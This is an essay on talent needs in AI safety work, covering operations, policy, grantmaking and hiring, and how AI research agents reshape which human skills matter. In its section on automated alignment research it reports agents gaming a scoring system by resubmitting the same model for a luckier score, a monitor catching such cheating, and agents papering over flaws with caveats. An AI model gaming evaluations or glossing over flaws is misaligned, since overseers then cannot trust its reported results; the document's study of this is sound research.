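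*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* relies less on leaders' opinions. It covers three years of advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board and finds that leadership posts most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, while research and technical skills mattered much less. The advertisements are good evidence of what employers asked for, but they don't show which posts were hard to fill, because they don't record how many excellent candidates applied.

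### Which jobs an outsider can do at once

A hospital accountant could run payroll at an AI safety organisation in her first week. The steps are clear, the job has a standard title, and a manager can easily check the result. The table orders the main kinds of work by how much knowledge of the field employers usually want.

| Work | What the person decides | Knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, payroll, legal advice | How to follow the law and pay people on time | Little |
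| Personnel or computer systems | Which tools and procedures the staff use | Little or some |
| Research management | Whether a project is on track and what is holding it up | Some, though employers disagree |
| Programme management | What a fellowship or workshop should achieve and how to judge it | Considerable |
| Chief of staff, chief operating officer | Many things a leader would otherwise decide | A great deal |

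Even roles that seem easy to fill can be hard to fill. 80,000 Hours knew of several organisations that had struggled to find a good bookkeeper. Small organisations also tend to want staff who know more about the field than large ones do, because the person who does the accounts may also have to run a conference.

Research management may have become open to people from more backgrounds. The older operations article says the role often requires graduate study. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* said that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could become excellent research managers. Research managers fit MATS's description of amplifiers. Employers have trouble finding them, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves.

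The main dispute is over how quickly an experienced manager can learn about AI safety. Several people in the interview study thought a few weeks were enough for most generalist jobs. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to deal with outside institutions. That person learned what they needed within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. On this view, an employer should hire someone with ten years of management experience and teach them about AI, because it can't teach that experience.

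A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand thought that learning so quickly would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provided. People in the field have very different pictures of what will happen, and a newcomer can reduce each one to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they have understood it, a mistake he said he had made himself. He also worried that an organisation could never promote a manager who didn't understand its strategy, which would be awkward for everyone.

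Suppose a non-profit has $3 million and needs an office. A chief operating officer from an ordinary charity might sign a five-year lease to get a lower rent and keep a year's costs in reserve. If the directors expect AI to transform the world within three years, they may want a short lease and prefer to spend the reserve now. Even a skilled officer who doesn't know this will make the wrong decision, and one who asks the directors about every such decision won't save them much time. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such questions.

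The evidence on both sides is thin, consisting of one successful hire, some interviewees' opinions and the doubts of a reader who says he has relatively little management experience. Weeks are probably enough for somebody who negotiates with outside institutions and can ask a colleague about the difficult points, but probably not for a chief of staff who answers the director's email.

Promoting people from inside also has drawbacks. One interviewee described operations staff with no background in the work, whose decisions other people had to correct. Another described researchers who became managers out of a sense of duty and learned on the job. An organisation that can't decide whether to promote an insider or hire an outsider could give an experienced outsider a month's paid contract, some reading and one real decision to write up. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations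 underuse such contracts.

### Policy work

In the 2018 survey, 23 leaders said that the community needed more government and policy experts, but only seven wanted them for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the others had in mind jobs in government, at outside think tanks or at organisations that did not exist yet. The evidence has hardly improved since. The spring review's findings on policy were its least certain, and the most complete public account it found was three years old.

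A policy analyst who wants a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents to the government has to know which committee handles the bill, which agency could receive the reports, and the deadline for changing the bill's text. She needs good relationships with staff in both parties, because a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election. If the companies' lobbyists are winning, she has to judge whether a weaker reporting duty this year is better than none. She also has to write a memo that explains the problem without technical terms and proposes the exact legal wording to solve it.

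People can learn much of this without going to university. Bills, hearings and responses to public consultations are free to read. A newcomer could take the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, find the passage on outside auditors, and write two pages on what happens if a company ignores its auditor, including a clause to fix the problem. Work for a local council or an election campaign teaches negotiation. The people skills that Anna Salamon recommended to an 18-year-old in 2009 suit this work better than they suit most research.

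Contacts are much harder to get by studying alone. Employers often expect an internship or other experience of government, usually in an expensive capital city. Fellowships can help. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for work on EU policy, ranked second among the programmes that 38 leaders recommended in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), after BlueDot's courses and ahead of MATS. According to the spring review, at least a few of the 15 to 20 policy fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because they had trouble finding applicants who met their standards.

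Some jobs have formal requirements that talent and persistence can't replace. The US government gives security clearances only to US citizens, with rare exceptions. EU institutions normally hire EU citizens, and their administrators need a university degree. Lawyers need a licence to practise. But members of the US Congress choose their own staff and needn't insist on a degree, and advocacy groups can hire whom they like. The self-taught web developer from Poland could therefore work for a non-profit in Brussels without a visa, but she would need a degree to become an administrator at the European Commission.

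### Grantmaking, security and research with people

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects get grants, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million divided among 60 people averages more than $3 million each. They need to find the weak point in a proposal quickly, know who else is working on the problem, and recognise when a referee is being polite rather than candid.

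80,000 Hours recommends that aspiring grantmakers become experts in a field first, but some funders hire people soon after university. One grantmaker at Coefficient Giving started there straight after graduate school. Critics complain that grantmakers who judge proposals for political advocacy have rarely done such work. A grantmaker who works on AI policy replied that even advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked, because results come late and have many causes. That is true, but advocacy experience can still help a grantmaker recognise an unrealistic budget or an applicant who exaggerates how well they know a senator.

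Information security is a better prospect for people who have skills but no degree. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found it to be a very important skill at the leading AI companies, and according to the spring review, nearly half of those companies' posts on the job board required it. AI safety has few training programmes for security specialists, but people can learn the work in ordinary jobs, and many employers outside the field accept experience and professional certificates in place of a degree. A network administrator who has spent eight years securing a bank's systems already has much of what an AI company needs to protect its models. A beginner would do better to start in a security job outside the field, such as at a bank.

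Few AI safety researchers study people directly, even though many of the harms they worry about happen to people. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier could have a second model play the user. This is quick and cheap, but the researcher may learn little about real people. The researcher could instead recruit several hundred users, randomly assign half of them to a different version of the chatbot, and interview some of the participants a month later. That study requires someone who can write neutral questions, detect fraudulent participants, protect people's privacy and analyse long interviews.

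For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and AI ethics about research that studies people to understand AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers, governance researchers and "sociotechnical" researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it) all said it would be useful to do more of this research than they currently did. Technical researchers valued it less than sociotechnical researchers did and collaborated less often with other disciplines.

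The experts rated how much each obstacle held them back, from 0 (no effect) to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.9 among technical researchers but only 0.87 among sociotechnical ones, so a psychologist or an experienced interviewer could help a technical team with methods. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a paper based only on computation at less than $1,000. Prestige was also an obstacle for a woman in a highly theoretical group, who avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss such research as women's work.

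Bo and colleagues recruited interviewees mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and about two-thirds of them had a doctorate or were working on one. People who already liked this kind of research were probably more willing to give an interview. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles than of how many researchers want to overcome them.

A university post matters more here than in most AI safety work, because experiments on people normally need approval from an ethics committee, which universities have and many non-profits and companies don't. One non-profit in the study funds fellowships for university students and leaves the experiments to them. Someone without a university post could join such a project as an interviewer or recruiter, or pay a commercial ethics board for a review, but would struggle to run a large study alone.

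### Hiring through personal connections

Relying on colleagues' recommendations can close a field to outsiders, though employers have good reasons to trust them. Participants in the interview study described a young workforce with similar backgrounds. One said that colleagues in AI safety were on average far younger than in any other sector they had worked in. Managers who had spent their careers in the field found it hard to judge a CV from government, consulting or industry.

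Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader criticism in a 2024 study of the field's culture. They described AI safety as a community formed from overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future. Its members meet on the same web forums, take advice from the same career services, enter the same prize competitions and cite one another's research and forecasts. In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Bo and colleagues cite the study among criticisms that these ties make the field ideologically uniform and exclude outsiders.

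Referrals could easily have this effect even if nobody intends it. If most staff came through the same few university groups and conferences, most of the people they can recommend did too. A shared mistake is then harder to notice, because the people most likely to object don't get interviews. But the criticism doesn't show that the shared beliefs are wrong, and a field that studies a danger will attract people who already think it is serious.

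Organisations have practical reasons for wanting mission alignment, meaning a candidate's commitment to the organisation's purpose, as judged by the people hiring. 80,000 Hours found that staff who cared less about effective altruism were much more likely to leave, and replacing them takes a lot of time. Operations staff get little praise when things go well, so believing in the purpose helps them stay motivated. Another reason is that they make many small decisions about risk and spending that nobody checks.

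These reasons were not as widely shared as the article suggests. The leaders surveyed in 2018 said that general mental ability, judgement and fit with the team most often decided whom they hired, and they showed less interest in a candidate's involvement in effective altruism. Some also asked for more ethnic and gender diversity, and for mid-career people who had worked at well-run organisations. In 2026 interviewees were still asking for experienced people from outside, so the problem doesn't seem to be easing quickly.

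Part of the difficulty is that employers can mistake knowing the field's vocabulary for commitment. A hospital manager may care deeply about the danger from AI and never have heard of scalable oversight, while a recent graduate may have learned the right terms at a weekend retreat. The manager can acquire the knowledge she lacks, but in a short interview she may seem uncommitted. Some interviewees thought that testing for commitment was mostly unnecessary, because anyone who accepts the pay and uncertainty of these jobs has already shown it. That argument is weaker for the best-paid posts. In August, 80,000 Hours (2026) was offering £112,000 to £130,000 in London to run its database of candidates.

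According to the advertisement for that post, roughly half of the people hired in searches that 80,000 Hours ran had never been in its database. They may have answered a public advertisement or been recommended by a friend.

For operations jobs, at least, most of the employers interviewed relied on a work test, such as planning an event or fixing a muddled budget. A candidate who doesn't know the director can do as well on this as one who does. If the markers don't know who wrote each answer, and ask for references only afterwards, a candidate from outside the network has a fair chance of reaching the interview.

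## Which human skills count as AI does more of the research, 2025 to 2026

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to take over much of junior staff's technical work within two to five years. In 2026 researchers began to measure how much of a research project AI agents could already do. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. If agents can do the programming and run the experiments, research teams will need people with different skills, and newcomers may find it harder or easier to join.

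### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude agents a common task in AI safety. A model misbehaves in a known way, and the researcher has to find a training method that stops it. The ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, the experiment ran like this:

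1. Four agents search the literature and write a survey of existing methods.
2. Five other agents each propose a method, describe it in a short paper and program it.
3. Another copy of Claude reads the code and rejects any method that breaks the rules, for instance by training on the test questions.
4. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests and checks that it hasn't become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
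6. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closes. If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap:

(0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

The agents found useful methods for all ten failures. In each case the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

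For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

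The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model use. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

Even so, Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas with no chance to improve them, while the agents saw every result and tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Most researchers expect their first attempt to fail, and they learn from it.

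Picking the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance, because some of the variation is luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high, compared with only about two points for the best of four human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

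In a second comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This is bad news for anyone whose main contribution is suggesting the next training method to try, but all the agents had first read a survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

People still made some important decisions, including which failures to study, which tests to use and what the rules were. When the agents tried to raise their score on only one test, the gains didn't generalise, so it mattered a lot that people had picked several different tests. People also had to define cheating. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

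In another trial, closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the gap could be wider on other problems.

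Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. A company that wants to know whether its next model will behave safely has to weigh many kinds of evidence, and may not find out for years whether it weighed them correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then release an unsafe model while confident that it was safe.

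### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had no score to improve. They used the main questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

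For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. On a scale from one to six, the paper on personas scored two and the one on tables scored one, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering, including large literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers that kept crashing. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators, though specialists, had underestimated the agents' engineering ability and predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

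The agents' judgement was much worse. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that the model had no internal signal for it. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments. When the reviewers found a serious flaw, the agents usually added a caveat and kept the experiment. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

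Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which could have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. But neither paper was a borderline case. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems.

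The two studies are compatible, because agents did well when people had already defined success and badly when the agents had to define it themselves. In mid-2026 people were still useful for designing fair tests, noticing when a small experiment couldn't rule out a good idea, and abandoning projects that had stopped making sense. These abilities are a large part of what MATS calls research taste.

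### Does automation take away the work beginners learn from?

Beginners have usually learned judgement by doing routine work. Someone who has spent a week finding out why a network won't learn will recognise a broken experiment more quickly next time. Employers could justify teaching beginners because the beginners wrote useful code while they learned.

If an agent can write that code for a few dollars an hour, hiring a beginner mostly uses up supervision time, which safety organisations are already short of. That gives them even more reason to hire only experienced people, so fewer beginners get the chance to gain experience.

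Some evidence suggests that using AI can hinder learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library and randomly gave some of them access to an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster.

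Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who mostly had it write the code. Beginners may therefore be able to avoid much of the loss by asking for explanations, although people who do so may already be better learners. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show what happens after two years in a job.

It is less clear that experienced programmers get more out of AI. MATS heard this from employers, but had no measurements. In earlier field experiments with 4,867 programmers at three large companies, Kevin Cui and colleagues found that programmers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and that less experienced ones gained more. That assistant only suggested the next few lines of code. Agents write whole features, so a user who can't recognise a bad design can do much more damage with them.

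### Or does it let more people do research?

Suppose a nurse suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who sound frightened. In 2022 she would have needed a programmer or several months of study to test this. Now she can write 60 medical questions, each in a calm and a frightened version, and have an AI agent run them through the chatbot and get another model to grade the answers. She might have a result the same day for a few dollars.

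Suppose the answers to frightened patients score 12 points lower. She reads 40 of them and finds that the grader took points off for reassuring sentences, although the medical advice was just as good. Her experience helps her notice this, where a machine-learning engineer might not have. But she might not notice if the agent's code had silently dropped every question the chatbot refused to answer. She needs to know what to check, or know someone who does, even if she isn't a good programmer herself.

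The best argument that automation helps newcomers is as much about faster learning as about access to research. If agents cut the time it takes to test an idea from six months to two weeks, a beginner could get about 25 results a year instead of two and develop research taste much faster. This works only if the beginner predicts each result and then examines it, and it works best for questions that a short experiment can answer.

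The two arguments could both be true, but they imply different changes in hiring. If beginners are losing the work they learned from, we would expect employers to hire a smaller share of juniors and ask for longer records of achievement. If agents are opening research to more people, we would expect employers to ask for less programming and machine learning and recruit from more fields.

### Who gets hired at Anthropic

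The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a financial interest in them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that juniors made up a shrinking share of the company's technical positions. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. When Anthropic surveyed its managers in April 2026, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

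Anthropic also tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer people. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees went from 61% to 56% of the workforce. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 employees before and 3,000 afterwards. The number of junior technical staff would have been:

- before: 1,000 × 0.61 × 0.21 ≈ 128
- after: 3,000 × 0.56 × 0.14 ≈ 235

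The number of juniors employed probably rose, though the percentages don't all cover exactly the same period. But Anthropic was hiring fewer juniors than before, unless technical hiring also tripled.

AI may not explain the whole change. Anthropic has become famous and rich, so it can probably attract experienced people who would have turned it down two years earlier. It also sells the product that, according to its report, does junior work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the report's motives and framing, shortly before a possible stock-market listing. The managers reported what they believed, and the figures cover all technical staff, most of whom don't work on safety.

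The same study partly supports the more hopeful argument. Financial Express reports that coding sessions with agents among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. A sales representative built a custom dashboard and a sales-tracking system in three to four hours. This shows that people outside engineering can make useful software, although a dashboard is much easier to check than a research result.

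Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the study as saying that hiring managers increasingly assess "judgment and commitment" instead of specialised skills that AI can replace. They mentioned a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5% of written technical assessments in 2024 and about 15% in 2026.

### The Anthropic Residency

In late 2026 Anthropic advertised the Anthropic Residency, which offers placements of six weeks to six months to people with successful careers elsewhere who want to move into full-time work on AI safety. Anthropic named professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (well above the ordinary senior grade) as the kind of people it wanted. Applicants didn't need a background in machine learning. The pay was equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and applications closed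 on 22 November.

Anthropic's stated reason was that, as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. It argued that senior people in quantitative fields often already have these skills and can learn machine learning during the programme. Residents get a mentor, computing resources and time set aside for study.

This is a big change in emphasis from earlier programmes. Anthropic advertised an earlier residency for people who could implement the basic ideas of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models. In 2022 OpenAI also invited mathematicians and physicists to its residency, but it encouraged self-taught people to apply too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said good candidates might be "fresh out of high school".

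The new Residency doesn't explicitly exclude people without degrees, such as a founder or engineer who never finished university. But an 18-year-old can't have led ambitious technical work for years. Technical ability still counts. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a copy of the British advertisement, lists a technical assessment, a research discussion and a reference check, and asks for people who can implement ideas quickly.

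It is uncertain how well judgement carries over from one field to another. Anthropic points out that many of its senior researchers started as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists, but these are the people for whom the move worked. A physics professor would probably notice at once that an experiment was too small, but would need longer to learn which safety problems matter and which solutions others have tried. The researchers who graded the agents' two papers could find the flaws partly because they had spent months on the same questions.

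### What other programmes asked for

Anthropic also advertised two fellowships that start in January 2027. They mainly involve testing and improving Claude's reasoning in other subjects, so they are only partly safety work. The table compares them with the Residency and the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's main research programme for newcomers to AI safety.

| Programme | Record it asks for | Technical skills | Pay as a yearly rate |
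|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | Leadership of ambitious technical work | No machine-learning background needed | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| STEM Fellowship | Doctorate and several years' experience | Machine learning helpful but optional | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Doctorate, finished or nearly so, or equivalent research experience | Everyday use of Claude and Claude Code, its coding agent | $300,000 to $500,000 |
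| Fellows Program | No previous experience required | Fluent Python | About $200,000 |

NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* gives the terms for scientists, and Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* gives those for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others. A philosopher who has never studied programming can apply, which fits the second argument. But the three best-paid programmes are all aimed at people with a substantial record, which fits the first.

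The route for newcomers is still open. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in the Fellows Program since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. In an advertisement from about January 2026, Anthropic said it had offered full-time jobs to over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined, and that some colleagues never went to college. It doesn't say how many never went or when they joined, so the page is poor evidence of a school-leaver's chances in late 2026.

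*Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a much larger Anthropic programme for people at the start of their careers, a $150 million plan to teach 1,000 of them to use Claude and place them in American non-profits for a year. They might learn to manage projects and to notice when an AI system has made a mistake, but they won't be doing AI safety research.

One company's terms don't establish what the whole field wants, and MATS was still inviting technical researchers with no machine learning experience. But the company's terms fit the two experiments fairly well. An experienced scientist who couldn't program neural networks was in a better position than in 2022, while a beginner whose main skill was writing code was probably in a worse one.

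Beginners can now finish more projects, but a finished project is weaker evidence of their skill. They can partly make up for this by publishing their decisions as well as their results. A useful write-up would include what they expected, which idea they dropped, how large a test they ran before dropping it, and which of the AI agent's mistakes they caught. An employer can ask about all of these in an interview.

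### Will judgement and mathematics stay human strengths?

Human judgement may not keep its advantage for long. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that human graders considered most serious, but listed them among many trivial ones. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents. The experiments can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models on more papers.

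Anthropic is also paying experts to help its models develop the kind of judgement that experts now supply. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, the company wants scientists and mathematicians because its models lack experimental judgement and struggle to plan long projects. The fellows build difficult tests of these abilities, and tests from an earlier group of more than 20 fellows already influence how Anthropic trains Claude.

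Some mathematical skills look even less secure. In 2012, MIRI wanted people as able as olympiad medallists. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked OpenAI's.

Proving theorems is well suited to automation because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. An agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, much as Chen's agents kept the training methods that scored best. A talented person who spends several years learning to prove difficult theorems may therefore find that an agent can do much of that work by the time they finish.

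Choosing what to prove is harder to automate than proving it, because the choice can't be checked as cleanly as a proof. Suppose a mathematician defines a safe AI as one that never disobeys an instruction, and an agent proves that a design meets this definition. The proof may be perfect, but the AI would still help a user who told it to make a weapon. A proof checker can't find that mistake because it lies in the definition. Finding the right definition is a large part of the work in several of the open problems that Levine offered to mathematicians in 2026, so these problems still need people who can connect the mathematics to what an AI system might do.
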